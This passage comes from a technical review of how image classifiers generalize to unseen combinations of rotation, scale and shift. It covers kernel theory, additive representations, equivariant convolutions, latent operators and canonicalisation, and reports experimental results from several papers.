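| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.82 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Making the two digits less alike corrects the prediction, and so does making the two poses of one digit more alike. The second change helps more here.

With a class-shared split, both digits in the example lack the same pose, so only two training images remain and the prediction becomes $(p - q)/(1 - q)$. For the first row of the table this is −0.33. The prediction is still wrong, but by less, because the rival digit no longer has a training image in the missing pose. The sign now depends only on whether a digit resembles its own other pose more than it resembles the other digit.

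### Separated classes and dense orbits

Perin and Deny draw the same two conditions from the general formula. Moving the classes apart strengthens the alternating pattern, so $\lambda_N$ grows and the numerator shrinks. Adding angles brings neighbouring copies of a digit closer together. This makes many of the other eigenvalues tiny, so their inverses become huge and the denominator grows.

Perin and Deny tested the formula on random pairs of digits from different classes, and the spectral error closely followed the exact error. With further approximations, they extended the formula to ten classes with 13 handwritten examples each and compared its predicted accuracy with that of an ordinary trained perceptron. Both rose gradually as the number of angles increased. A network that had learned the rule "rotation does not change the digit" should have improved abruptly, since the rule works for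 any number of angles. They conclude that extra angles help only by placing training images closer to the missing one.

On a transformation grid, this suggests that test cells closer to a trained cell are easier, and so the balanced split is easier than the corner split. But the formula covers only one transformation, with a single image missing, and the transformation must return to its starting point after $N$ steps, which scaling does not do. An appendix extends the theory to any finite group, including groups in which the order of transformations matters, but the experiment there rotates, flips and changes the sign of a random four-pixel picture. No one has used the extended theory to calculate the loss on a grid of angles, scales and shifts.

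### What convolution changes

A convolutional network can end by flattening its last layer of features into a long list and connecting every entry to the output, or by averaging each feature over all positions, called *global average pooling*. Perin and Deny show that whether shifting the image is harmless depends on this choice.

With pooling, a digit and its shifted copy have the same averaged features, so they are as similar to each other as an image is to itself. In the worked example this means $p = 1$. Then $\lambda_1 = 0$, its inverse is infinite, and the spectral error is zero as long as the two digits differ. If the network flattens its final features instead, the error is not guaranteed to be zero, even for shifts. Perin and Deny confirmed both predictions on digits that moved along one axis and re-entered on the opposite side. The flattened network generalized poorly to the missing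 position, and the pooled one made no error beyond rounding.

Neither design is guaranteed to work for rotation. The pooled network still did surprisingly well, with low but non-zero errors on pairs of rotated digits. Perin and Deny speculate that rotated copies of a digit share local details, which pooling collects wherever they occur. When they used filters that did not overlap, the network misclassified some pairs. The spectral formula was also less accurate for the pooled network, so its success remains partly unexplained.

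The guarantee for shifts also fails in many large networks. They pool at the end but skip positions in earlier layers, so small shifts can change their answers. Azulay and Weiss trained a convolutional network without any skipping on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Its answers did not change under shifts, even for photographs shrunk to sizes absent from training. It was about 80 per cent accurate, similar to a version with skipping. However, this design requires too much extra computation to be practical for large images.

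### What the infinite-width assumption leaves open

In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, but in real networks it changes. Perin and Deny cite work by Fort and colleagues in which a finite network's kernel became better suited to the task within a few epochs. A network might therefore fail to recognize an upside-down 4 with its initial kernel but recognize it with the kernel it has after training.

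This did not happen in Perin and Deny's experiments with small networks of ordinary width, which used standard starting weights and MNIST digits. Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out a different result with other starting weights, deeper networks or larger datasets such as ImageNet. Their mathematics establishes the failure only for fixed kernels. For networks that change their kernel, the evidence is a handful of experiments in which the kernel did not change enough.

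### Representations that add up

The additive theory describes a representation that would make the missing combinations easy. Take a grid of angles and scales, and let $u_{ij}$ be the representation of a digit at angle $i$ and scale $j$. The representation is *additive* if it is the sum of one vector for the angle and one for the scale:

$$u_{ij} = a_i + b_j.$$

Three cells then determine the fourth, because

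$$u_{22} = (a_1 + b_2) + (a_2 + b_1) - (a_1 + b_1) = u_{12} + u_{21} - u_{11}.$$

Suppose the upright, full-size digit has the representation (1, 1), the tilted full-size digit (4, 1), and the upright small digit (1, 3). The tilted small digit must be at (4, 3), the fourth corner of a parallelogram, even if no such digit appears in training.

On a larger grid, the training cells must also form a connected pattern. Picture the angles and scales as dots, with a line between an angle and a scale whenever training includes that cell. If a path of lines joins every dot to every other, the trained cells determine all the rest. In the band design with $n = 4$ and $k = 2$, angle 1 occurs with scales 1 and 2, and angle 2 with scales 2 and 3. The missing cell with angle 1 and scale 3 follows by going along the path:

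$$u_{13} = u_{12} - u_{22} + u_{23}.$$

Compare a training set with the same number of cells in two separate blocks:

```
Band          Two blocks

##..          ##..
.##.          ##..
..##          ..##
#..#          ..##
```

Each value has two partners in both designs, but in the two-block design no path connects the upper angles to the right-hand scales. Adding any vector to $a_3$ and $a_4$ and subtracting it from $b_3$ and $b_4$ leaves every training cell unchanged, while $u_{13}$ depends on the vector chosen. The number of partners per value is therefore not enough to describe a split.

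By the same reasoning, the cross split has the minimum number of training cells needed to determine the rest. Three factors with four values each have 12 vectors, but two are redundant because a constant can move between factors without changing any sum. That leaves 10 unknowns, and the cross split has exactly 10 training cells. If the representation were fully additive, these would determine the other 54. Dinh and Deny's baseline network lost accuracy quickly as soon as digits moved along both axes, so it evidently either lacked such a representation or did not use it.

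### The proof that two partners are enough

Uselis and colleagues use this algebra to prove a theorem about classifiers (Proposition 4.1). If two factors have $n$ values each, and each value of one occurs with just two values of the other in training, a linear classifier can learn to identify both values correctly in all $n(n-2)$ unseen combinations. With ten values per factor, 20 training combinations would be enough for the other 80.

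The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The representation is exactly additive, in the unseen cells as well as the trained ones.
- The $2n$ vectors span $2n - 1$ dimensions, which in the proof gives each factor directions of its own. If tilting and shrinking moved the representation in the same direction, a linear classifier could confuse them.
- The training cells form the connected band above, with equally many images in each, and all other factors vary evenly inside every cell.

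The proof recovers the vectors from $2n$ equations, one per training cell. The proof's claim that this system has full rank is incorrect, because the sum of all cells on the diagonal equals the sum of all cells beside it, so one equation always follows from the others. The vectors can still be recovered because the proof also centres the vectors of each factor around zero, which removes the remaining freedom.

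Additivity is the strongest assumption. Making it means assuming most of the generalization in question, because a representation that is additive in the unseen cells keeps its structure on images the network never trained on. The proposition shows how useful this structure would be, but not that training produces it.

Additivity also doesn't guarantee that an ordinary final layer gets the unseen cells right. Suppose a classifier scores 7 above 4 by 3 points for an upright, full-size 7. Tilting the digit reduces that lead by 2 points, and so does shrinking it. The tilted 7 and the small 7 each keep a lead of 1, so the classifier is right on every training cell. For the small, tilted 7, the lead falls to −1, so the classifier gets it wrong. A classifier that ignored the directions for tilt and size would do better, but nothing in the training images favored it.

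### How additive are trained networks?

Uselis and colleagues measured additivity as the share of the variation in a network's representations that a sum of one vector per value can reproduce. This share, which they call $R^2$, is 1 for a perfectly additive representation. They compared $R^2$ with the accuracy of a new final layer fitted on all combinations.

With fewer than about 10 per cent of the combinations in training, even the new final layer identified the factors correctly less than 80 per cent of the time, so the features themselves were poor. Between 25 and 75 per cent coverage, the new layer reached 100 per cent accuracy, while the original one still made many errors on unseen combinations. The network had extracted the right information, but its original final layer misclassified the unseen combinations because of where they lay in the feature space. Above 75 per cent coverage,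 $R^2$ exceeded 0.8, the vectors for the two factors were close to perpendicular, and most of the loss on unseen combinations disappeared.

So additivity and accuracy rise together, as the theory would suggest, but this is weaker evidence that additivity causes the accuracy. Uselis and colleagues computed $R^2$ over all combinations, so at high coverage most of the cells included are training cells. Similarity is another possible explanation, because the study spread the chosen values evenly over each factor's range, so raising $n$ also narrows the step from one size or angle to the next. The accuracy gained by adding values could come partly from denser orbits, as Perin and Deny would predict, except for factors such as digit class that have no natural order.

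### Why rotation, scaling and shifts need not add up

Pixels are not additive. For example, an image with one bright pixel can be shifted one place to the right, one place up, or both. The additive rule predicts the double shift by adding the two singly shifted images and subtracting the original. This gives two bright pixels and one of negative brightness, but the true image has a single bright pixel, one place up and to the right of where it started.

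The additive rule also fails for coordinates. A speck of ink at (10, 0) moves to (0, 10) under a quarter turn and to (5, 0) when the digit shrinks by half. Adding both changes puts the speck at (−5, 10), but it belongs at (0, 5), because scaling multiplies the coordinates that the rotation produces. Rotations and shifts interact similarly when the shift comes first, because the rotation then turns the shift too.

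A network could still arrive at an additive representation by storing angle, size and position in separate entries. Its layers would have to compute these from the pixels, in the unseen cells too, and a training script that rewards only the name of the digit never asks for them. (An alternative is to represent each transformation as a matrix and combine transformations by multiplication, as some specially designed networks do.)

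### What a kernel can do with familiar parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, bring additivity and kernel regression together. They consider kernels in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share. A small, tilted digit is then equally similar to every small digit that is not tilted, whatever its angle. For two factors with values $i$ and $j$, they prove that the output on a training cell has the form

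$$f(i, j) = f_1(i) + f_2(j) + f_{12}(i, j).$$

The last term is specific to one pair, so the model can use it to fit any training labels. For a pair absent from training, this term drops out, and the model can only add up one value for each factor.

With three factors, the model also keeps a term for each pair of values that occurs in training. Training includes all three pairs in cell 213 of the balanced split, so the model can use all three pair terms there. In the corner split with c = 1, cell 222 contains no trained pair, so only the single-value terms remain. If the right answer depends on how angle and size interact, the model can still predict it in the balanced split but not in cell 222. This may help explain why accuracy on dSprites drops sharply between the corner splits with c = 2 and c = 1.

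Lippl and Stachenfeld name two reasons why a model may fail at a task it can solve in principle. In a *memorization leak*, the model stores part of the answer in a term specific to one training pair, so that part is missing for a new pair. *Shortcut bias* arises when one factor happens to predict the label in training, as colour predicted the digit in the experiments of Uselis and colleagues. Lippl and Stachenfeld report that their theory also captures the behaviour of convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on such tasks.

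Their kernels are more orderly than real images, for which a rotation of 15 degrees is closer to 30 than to 45. The kernels also guarantee that two pictures of the same digit count as similar at any pair of angles. This can fail badly for pixels, and Perin and Deny give the example of an upside-down 4, which may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. The practical question is therefore whether training can make pixel similarities orderly, and whether the improvement extends to images outside the training set.

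### Does learned invariance carry over to new cases?

*Data augmentation*, which adds randomly shifted, resized or rotated copies of images to the training set, is the usual way to attempt such an improvement. Azulay and Weiss distinguish two things a network might learn from it. With full invariance to shifts, shifting any picture leaves the network's answer unchanged. Partial invariance holds only for pictures similar to those in training, but it is enough to classify every training image correctly.

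Photographers tend to centre their subjects and fill the frame, so ImageNet covers a narrow range of sizes and positions. Networks trained on it are only partly invariant to changes in either. When Azulay and Weiss placed photographs in a frame at about the size the networks expected, moving or resizing the photograph by one pixel changed the networks' answer about 10 per cent of the time. At less than half that size, the figure rose to about 30 per cent for the more modern networks.

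The black frame may explain these changes, but Azulay and Weiss also ran a test without it, using ordinary crops ranked by their resemblance to training images. The answer almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but changed nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least typical. On CIFAR-10, random resizing and shifting during training helped mainly within the range of sizes the training had covered. Stability under shifts at one size therefore did not carry over to other sizes, though these figures measure how often answers change, not how often they are wrong.

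*Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* tested whether VGG16, a standard convolutional network, could recognize small pictures at new positions on a much larger black canvas. Every picture appeared at the left edge during training. A network trained from scratch on these pictures recognized them only at that edge. A network pretrained on ImageNet before the same training recognized them almost perfectly across the whole canvas.

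ImageNet was not essential. Training the network first on simpler pictures, scattered over the whole canvas, usually had the same effect on a different set of objects. This failed mostly when the first set was simple and the second was complex. For example, after training on just two images, the network did poorly on every other set. To find out why, the experimenters compared the network's representations of an object at the left edge with those at other positions. After the first stage of training, these were very similar in nearly all cases, even for objects not used in that stage. The network had therefore learned an invariance that extended to new objects, but later training on complex pictures at one position erased it.

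The results look contradictory until one compares what each experiment left out.

| Experiment | Training covers | The test changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azulay and Weiss | Photographs of typical size, shifted and resized | Size, then a one-pixel change | Answers less stable at unusual sizes |
| VGG16 from scratch | All objects at one position | Position | Accurate only at the trained position |
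| VGG16 with earlier training | Other objects at many positions, then new objects at one | Position of the new objects | Mostly accurate, unless later training interferes |
| Perin and Deny | Nine digits at every angle, one digit without its upright pose | The missing pose | Much lower accuracy |

VGG16 trained from scratch had no training images of anything at the other positions, so a network that ignores position and one that does not would fit its training data equally well. Comparing the last two rows is more informative, because in both cases the training data included other classes across the full range of the transformation.

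Two differences probably matter. First, a convolutional network already detects the same strokes at every position, so only its later layers need to learn to ignore their position, while rotation changes which filters respond in the first place. Second, in Perin and Deny's experiment, many training images with other labels appeared in the missing pose, whereas the empty parts of VGG16's canvas had no images with misleading labels during the second stage. No experiment has yet varied these two differences separately.

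The spectral theory is also consistent with the success. Earlier training gave VGG16 a new kernel, in which an object and its shifted copy are nearly identical. In the worked example, this amounts to raising $p$ from 0.2 towards 1, which makes the prediction for the missing image correct. However, the fixed-kernel theory cannot predict when training will change the kernel in this way.

An experimenter can, however, check for the change directly by comparing a digit's representation in each held-out cell with the representations of the same digit and of other digits in a trained cell. If the other digits are closer, the network has not learned to disregard that combination of transformations, and any correct answers in the held-out cell have a more fragile basis. The check should come after all training, since a final round on a narrow set of poses can undo what earlier rounds achieved.

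## Do networks with built-in or learned symmetries close the gap?

Ordinary training doesn't determine how a network will classify images with combinations of transformations missing from its training data. Another approach is to design the network so that it must treat a tilted 7 like an upright one. Some designs do this exactly for a chosen set of transformations. Others learn from examples how a transformation changes the representation, then apply this to stronger or combined transformations.

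### Four rotations of one filter

A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small table of weights, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A *group-equivariant convolution* also rotates the filter. With four rotations, it applies the same filter at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and keeps all four results.

For example, a filter might have the weights (3, 1, 0, 0) for the four neighbours of a pixel, in the order up, left, down, right. Turning the filter anticlockwise in quarter turns gives (0, 3, 1, 0), (0, 0, 3, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 3). If a digit has ink in the upper and left neighbours, the brightness values are (1, 1, 0, 0) and the four weighted sums are (4, 3, 0, 1). Turning the image a quarter turn anticlockwise about that pixel changes the brightness values to (0, 1, 1, 0) and the sums to (1, 4, 3, 0).

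The output is the same four numbers, shifted by one place. This property is called equivariance. The maximum is still 4 and the total is still 8, so keeping only the maximum or the total makes the result invariant. This step is called *pooling over the group*.

A practical network pools over angles and positions only at the end, and its later layers keep the four results separate until then. If it pooled after the first layer, it could detect two strokes in an image but not whether they were parallel, so it could hardly distinguish "=" from "+".

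### Why the guarantee covers combinations

Let $G$ be a group of rotations and shifts, and $\psi$ a filter. For each $g$ in $G$, the layer computes

$$[I \star \psi](g) = \sum_x I(x)\,\psi(g^{-1}x).$$

Now transform the image by some $h$ in the group, so that the brightness at $x$ becomes $I(h^{-1}x)$. Writing $y = h^{-1}x$ gives

$$[(h \cdot I) \star \psi](g) = \sum_y I(y)\,\psi\big((h^{-1}g)^{-1}y\big) = [I \star \psi](h^{-1}g).$$

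As $g$ runs through the whole group, so does $h^{-1}g$. The layer therefore produces the same numbers in a different order, and pooling over all of them gives the same value. (If the group includes scaling, the sum also needs a correction for the change in area.)

Here $h$ can be any member of the group, including a quarter turn followed by a shift of 4 pixels. The argument holds for any weights, trained or random. So a network trained only on upright, centred digits will give the same answer for a digit in every cell that the group can reach. On the same source images, accuracy in those held-out cells equals accuracy in the trained cells for any choice of split.

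A network that mistakes an upright 7 for a 1 will also make the same mistake in every other cell.

The guarantee requires more computation, because the network computes a copy of each result for every combination of angle and scale. Eight angles and four scales make 32 copies. The full affine group has four parameters besides the two shifts, so eight values for each of these four would make 4,096 copies. In *The Good, the Efficient and the Inductive Biases*, a dissertation on efficiency in deep learning, Romero (2024) reports that designs that preserve symmetries need less data and fewer parameters but more computation.

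### Where the guarantee ends

By design, a four-rotation network gives a digit the same answer at 30, 120, 210 and 300 degrees, so its training images need to cover only a quarter of the circle. But no two angles in the 64-cell grid differ by a quarter turn, so this symmetry does not guarantee that the network will generalize from one angle on the grid to another.

More filter angles narrow the gap. With $N$ evenly spaced angles, a digit can be as much as $180/N$ degrees away from the nearest one. A speck of ink 10 pixels from the centre is then displaced by up to 7.7 pixels with 4 angles, 3.9 with 8 and 0.9 with 36. Keeping the displacement within half a pixel, the tolerance suggested earlier for treating two cells as one, takes about 64 angles. Most of these angles don't line up with the pixel grid, so the network has to interpolate and the equivariance becomes approximate.

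A network with filters of several sizes can handle only a limited range of scales, because sizes don't repeat the way angles do after a full turn. Suppose a network applies a filter in a large, a medium and a small version, and a digit produces the results (1, 6, 2), where 6 is the best match. If the digit shrinks by one step, the small version matches it best, and the 6 moves to the last place. If the digit shrinks by another step, the best match would need a smaller filter than the network has, so the 6 drops off the list and pooling no longer returns it.

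The proof assumes that the transformed image still contains the whole object and that filters work the same way everywhere. But near the edge of the frame, filters usually cover some of the zeros that the network adds as padding, so a digit there can produce different results from the same digit in the middle.

### A network that is stable only under shifts

A guarantee for one transformation does not extend to the others. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* with VGG-16, whose usual final layers depend on where each feature lies in the image. They kept the pretrained filters, inserted global average pooling at different points in the network, and trained the new final layers on 60,000 photographs from 160 ImageNet classes.

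At test time, they moved the photographs by up to 50 pixels in each direction. To avoid black borders, they tiled each photograph into a mosaic, moved the mosaic and cut out its centre.

| Network | Average accuracy over all shifts | Average loss compared with centred photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary final layers | 64% | 9 points |
| Pooling at several depths | 63.6% | 5 points |
| Pooling once, before the final layer | 66.4% | 6 points |

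The accuracy of 66.4 per cent and the loss of 5 points that the paper's abstract reports together come from two different networks. Either way, pooling cut the loss by a third or more.

Average pooling brought no such benefit for rotation or scaling. Every version steadily lost accuracy as the photographs were rotated from 0 to 20 degrees. At 20 degrees, the ordinary network scored above 62 per cent, while the version with pooling at several depths did worst. Across scale factors from 0.1 to 2, every version was most accurate at the original size and became less accurate as the photographs shrank or grew. Average pooling discards a feature's position, but it doesn't make a filter that responds to vertical edges respond to tilted ones.

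Even the invariance to shifts was incomplete. In a small experiment on MNIST, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that accuracy rose and fell periodically as the digit moved, peaking when the shift was a multiple of the width of the network's earlier pooling windows. This agrees with Azulay and Weiss's explanation of why small shifts affect networks that skip positions.

### What affNIST measures

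A well-known test of equivariant designs is to train them on ordinary MNIST digits and test them on affNIST, a public set of MNIST digits altered by random affine maps. Apart from natural variation in handwriting, the training set covers only cell 000 of the transformation grid. Nearly every angle, scale and shift in the test set is unseen in training, so the test contains no held-out combinations in the strict sense.

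This test is fair to a network with a built-in symmetry, because the network's guarantee needs only one pose of each digit. But the guarantee must cover the transformations in the test. affNIST digits are also sheared, so a network equivariant only to rotations, uniform scalings and shifts has no guarantee for them, while one equivariant to the full affine group does. A network equivariant only to the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees has a guarantee for hardly any of the test digits, because a random angle is almost never one of those four.

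An ordinary network may score low on affNIST because the individual angles, sizes and positions are unfamiliar, because their combination is unfamiliar, or both. Testing the same network on digits with only one of these changes at a time, at the same strengths, would help separate these causes.

### Symmetry from an average of many networks

An exact guarantee of equivariance is also possible without a special architecture. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, studied the average output of many networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They proved that this average is equivariant if the networks are infinitely wide, the average covers all possible starting weights, and the training set includes every transformed version of every image. The result holds at every stage of training and for any input, however unlike the training images, even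 if the individual networks are not equivariant.

The kernel regression of the previous section, with its weighted sum of similarities to the training images, shows why. Turning the test image by $g$ has the same effect on these similarities as turning all the training images back:

$$k(g \cdot x,\, x_i) = k(x,\, g^{-1} \cdot x_i).$$

If every $g^{-1} \cdot x_i$ is also in the training set, with the same label and weight, the sum contains the same terms in a different order. If one of these transformed images is missing, a term has no counterpart and the prediction can change.

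The theorem therefore extends invariance to new images but not to new transformations. The training set in a cross split does not meet the condition, because it contains rotated digits and shifted digits but none that are both. Perin and Deny's training set did not meet it either, because they left out one pose of one digit.

Real ensembles meet the other conditions only approximately. Gerken and Kessel report that even small ensembles came close to equivariance in three tests, which used a physical model of magnetism, pictures of clothing and slides of tissue.

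### Turning shifts and scalings into sums

Another approach replaces the learned layers with a formula. In *Radon Cumulative Distribution Transform Subspace Modeling for Image Classification*, Shifat-E-Rabbi, Yin and colleagues (2020) use one that converts each image into a form in which shifting the image becomes addition and scaling it becomes multiplication.

The conversion first applies the *Radon transform*, which adds up the brightness along parallel lines to give a one-dimensional profile of the image for each direction $\theta$. The *cumulative distribution transform* then replaces each profile with a list of the positions where its running total reaches fixed fractions of its full sum.

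The second step is easiest to see with three equal specks of ink at positions 2, 4 and 9, which give the list (2, 4, 9). Moving the specks by 3 gives (5, 7, 12). Halving all distances gives (1, 2, 4.5). Halving and then moving gives

$$(4,\,5,\,7.5) = 0.5\,(2,\,4,\,9) + 3\,(1,\,1,\,1).$$

For a whole image with lists $q(\theta)$, scaling by $s$ and then shifting by $(t_x, t_y)$ gives

$$q'(\theta) = s\,q(\theta) + t_x\cos\theta + t_y\sin\theta.$$

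For each class, the method forms the space of all weighted sums of that class's training lists, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. It assigns a test image to the class whose space is nearest. Because every space contains the two shift terms, moving the object does not change the image's distance to any space. Scaling the object multiplies all the distances by $s$, so the nearest class stays the same. In the ideal calculation, the predicted class is therefore the same for every combination of scale and shift, including those absent from training.

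Shifat-E-Rabbi and colleagues tested the method on a dataset they called Affine-MNIST. Despite its name, it contains only shifts and scalings, and it differs from affNIST. Training used shifts of up to 7 pixels and scale factors between 0.9 and 1.2. The test used larger shifts together with scale factors between 1.5 and 2. The method's accuracy was about 10 per cent lower, on average, than when training and test digits had the same range of transformations. For three convolutional networks, the drop was 36 to 42 per cent. None of the methods used data augmentation.

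All the test images had unseen values for both factors, so this experiment measures extrapolation rather than performance on held-out combinations. The remaining loss of 10 per cent shows that the practical method falls short of the ideal calculation. This may be because it samples a limited number of lines and directions. It also keeps only enough of each class's space to account for 99 per cent of the variance, which may discard part of the shift terms.

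The formula also doesn't cover rotation, because rotating an image moves each profile to a different direction $\theta$ instead of adding something to it. The method counts all brightness as part of the object, which suits a digit on an empty background but not a photograph. On greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, all three convolutional networks reached a higher best accuracy than this method.

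### Learning an operator that undoes a rotation

Convolutions and formulas require the designer to know exactly how a transformation moves the pixels. Dinh and Deny let the network learn this from examples. Their *latent operator* is a matrix that changes the network's internal representation to match the transformation of the image.

An encoder $f$ first turns the image into 70 numbers, as in their plain baseline. In the fixed version of the method, the operator $\varphi$ moves these numbers around in blocks. With four numbers in a block, it would do this:

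$$\varphi(a, b, c, d) = (d, a, b, c).$$

For the ten rotation steps, each block has ten numbers and seven blocks fill the representation. The 14 positions along one axis require five blocks of 14. Applying the operator $k$ times should match $k$ steps of the real transformation $T$:

$$f(T^k x) = \varphi^k f(x).$$

The operator's movements are fixed, and the encoder has to learn a representation that fits them. During training, each digit appears in two versions, turned by $k_1$ and $k_2$ steps. The network knows both numbers and undoes the rotations in its representation:

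$$z_1 = \varphi^{-k_1} f(x_1), \qquad z_2 = \varphi^{-k_2} f(x_2).$$

Both results should now describe the same upright digit. The loss has one term for wrong class labels and another for any difference between the two:

$$L = L_{\text{class}}(z_1) + \lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert^2.$$

The classifier receives only $z_1$, so it never has to learn what a tilted digit looks like. Training covers up to two steps in either direction, but the network can apply the same matrix five times to undo a half turn. This works only if the encoder still follows the rule for digits turned further than any in training. Dinh and Deny note that no theory yet predicts how far the rule holds.

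They also tried a learned operator, which starts as a random rotation or reflection of the 70-dimensional space and changes during training. An extra loss term pushes $\varphi^{70}$ towards the identity, so that applying the operator 70 times changes nothing. They describe 70 as a generous upper limit that did not have to match the true number of steps. But 70 is a multiple of both true periods, 10 and 14, so an operator with either one meets this condition exactly. If the period were 12, which does not divide 70, the extra term would push training away from the correct operator, but the experiments include no such case.

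### Estimating the angle

At test time, the network isn't given a digit's rotation. Dinh and Deny first collect 2,000 reference digits with known angles and undo their rotations in the representation. For each new digit, they undo each of the ten possible rotations and compare every result with all the references, which takes 20,000 comparisons. With k = 1, they choose the rotation that gave the closest match, whatever the class of the matching digit.

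| Operator | Angle | Accuracy at trained angles | Accuracy at unseen angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Given | 95.6–96.0% | 95.6–95.8% |
| Fixed | Estimated, k = 1 | 86.7–87.0% | 85.8–86.6% |
| Learned | Given | 96.0–96.3% | 95.3–96.1% |
| Learned | Estimated, k = 1 | 85.4–89.3% | 85.6–87.4% |

With the fixed operator, accuracy drops by at most about a point when the angle is new, far less than with the plain baseline. Estimating the angle lowers accuracy much more, by about 9 points at both trained and unseen angles, so most of the remaining problem is finding the pose.

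The classifier often assigns the correct class even when its angle estimate is wrong. In a further test, repeated with five random selections of 2,000 references, the network found the correct angle for 71.5 per cent of digits but the correct class for 87.0 per cent. With 100 references, these figures fell to 54.2 and 76.1 per cent. With 5,000 references and a vote among the ten closest matches, they rose to 78.7 and 89.8 per cent.

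The learned operator extrapolated better in some cases than in others. For horizontal shifts, with the position estimated and k = 1, it scored between 92.2 and 94.2 per cent in the trained range but only 71.7 per cent at 14 pixels. Even when given the shift, it reached 83.7 per cent there. The fixed operator scored 89.6 per cent at the same position without being given the shift.

### Joint shifts with the answer supplied

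For shifts along both axes, Dinh and Deny apply two operators in sequence. The network encodes the image and undoes the horizontal shift, then passes the result through a second linear layer and undoes the vertical shift. They train on their cross split, which covers at most 27 of the 196 cells, using a loss that makes the corrected versions of the horizontally shifted digit and the vertically shifted digit more similar.

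In the heatmaps, both the fixed and the learned operator have high accuracy in most cells outside the trained cross. The learned operator does slightly better in some corners.

But the network received the true shift, and the plain baseline did not. The paper's appendix describes the input as undergoing a known combined transformation, which the network undoes with the matching operators. Because the digits wrap around the frame, anyone who knows the shift could instead undo it in the image and use a classifier trained on centred digits. The heatmaps therefore show that two separately trained operators work together, which is a real finding about the representation, but not that the network can recognize a digit when it must infer the combined shift.

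Estimating both shifts would mean choosing among 196 candidates instead of 14, and the same search with 2,000 references would take 392,000 comparisons per digit. The results for single transformations don't measure how much this would lower accuracy.

Two shifts are also an unusually easy pair, because their order doesn't matter. If a digit was rotated about the centre of the frame and then shifted, the network must undo the shift before the rotation. Scaling is a separate problem because the operator must return to its starting point after a fixed number of steps, but repeatedly enlarging or shrinking a digit never returns it to its original size.

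### Learned structure that does not carry over

Learned symmetries may not close the gap. Tonnaer studied representations in which each kind of transformation acts on a separate part, and found that they still generalized poorly to left-out combinations. Dinh and Deny regard such representations as a special case of latent operators, so the result is relevant to their approach too. A learned symmetry is fitted only to the training cells, whereas a group convolution builds the symmetry in for every cell. However, Tonnaer's set-up comes from experiments on networks that redraw images, and a network that fails to redraw an object may still classify it correctly.

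The same gap between drawing and naming affects a recent test that does involve rotation, translation and scaling. Pokel and Grewe (2026), in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, replace each layer's fixed table of weights with a library of simple parts. For every input, the network searches for a few parts that together explain it, and builds a temporary table $W$ from them:

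$$W = \sum_i g_i\,u_i s_i^{\top}.$$

Each part pairs an input pattern $s_i$ with an output pattern $u_i$, and most of the coefficients $g_i$ are zero. The hope is that the network can handle a new combination of transformations by selecting familiar parts in a new way.

Pokel and Grewe trained the network on digits undergoing one transformation at a time. They tested it with larger steps and with several digits transformed at once, so the test mixed unseen values with new combinations. The network's error grew more slowly than that of autoencoders that performed similarly on familiar cases.

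The network's task, however, was to reconstruct the motion that a transformation causes in the image, not to classify the digit. Motions may also be easier to combine than poses. For small steps, the change caused by rotating and scaling together is nearly the sum of the two separate changes, because the error is proportional to the product of the two step sizes. A picture of several digits is also close to a sum of single-digit pictures, but large changes to one digit don't add up in this way.

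### What each method needs to know in advance

The methods differ most in how much the designer must supply.

| Method | Prior knowledge | Training images required | Evidence on new transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group convolution | The exact transformations | One pose of each object | Proof, within the limits of angles, scales and borders |
| Global average pooling | That position does not matter | No special set | Smaller losses under shifts, no gain for rotation or scaling |
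| Ensemble with full augmentation | All the transformations | Every version of every image | Proof for new images only |
| Radon-transform classifier | Formulas for shift and scale, and an empty background | One pose of each object | About 10% lower accuracy on larger shifts and scales |
| Fixed latent operator | The number of steps in a full cycle | Pairs of images with known steps | 85.8–86.6% at unseen angles, joint shifts only when given |
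| Learned latent operator | A multiple of that number | Pairs of images with known steps | 85.6–87.4% at unseen angles, weaker for large horizontal shifts |
| Vector network | No list of transformations | Single transformations | Lower reconstruction error, no classification |

Separate encoders raised accuracy in tests by Camposampiero and colleagues, but they need a different kind of prior knowledge. The designer must know which factors exist and label them in the training images.

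A network with built-in invariance to quarter turns, and therefore to half turns, would score the same on Dinh and Deny's trained and unseen angles, apart from small effects of rounding and borders. Their five trained angles run from −72 to 72 degrees, and adding a half turn to each gives the five unseen angles. The network would not need to estimate the angle or use reference digits. If the trained angles were 0, 15 and 30 degrees and the test angle were 45, the same invariance would not guarantee equal accuracy at the test angle, while a latent operator could still apply its 15-degree step once more.

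## Can the transformation be undone at test time?

The latent operators of the previous section undo a transformation inside the network. A program can also undo it in the image before classification, without changing the classifier. Researchers call this *canonicalisation*, and they call the target pose, usually upright and centred, the *canonical form* of the image. The classifier then only has to be accurate on poses from its training set, so it hardly matters whether the original pose was a held-out combination or had unseen values. The hard part is finding out which transformation to undo.

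### Searching for a familiar pose

Most methods find it by trial and error. The program generates a list of candidate corrections, applies each one to the image, scores how familiar each result is to the classifier or to some other model, and classifies the most familiar one. If a low score $S$ means a familiar image, the canonical form of $x$ is

$$h(x) = (g^*)^{-1} \cdot x, \qquad g^* = \arg\min_g S(g^{-1} \cdot x).$$

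With 12 angles, 5 scales and 25 shifts (five positions along each axis), the list has 12 × 5 × 25 = 1,500 candidates for every image. This grid is still coarse, since its angles are 30 degrees apart and the closest one can be 15 degrees from the image's true rotation. Halving every step over the same ranges gives 24 × 9 × 81 = 17,496 candidates.

Searching one factor at a time is much cheaper. The program picks the best of 12 angles, then the best of 5 scales, then the best of 25 shifts, which takes only 42 candidates. But it has to choose the angle while the size and position are still wrong. Suppose a small, tilted digit gets these familiarity scores, where higher is more familiar:

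| | Size uncorrected | Size corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Angle uncorrected | 3 | 4 |
| Angle corrected | 2 | 9 |

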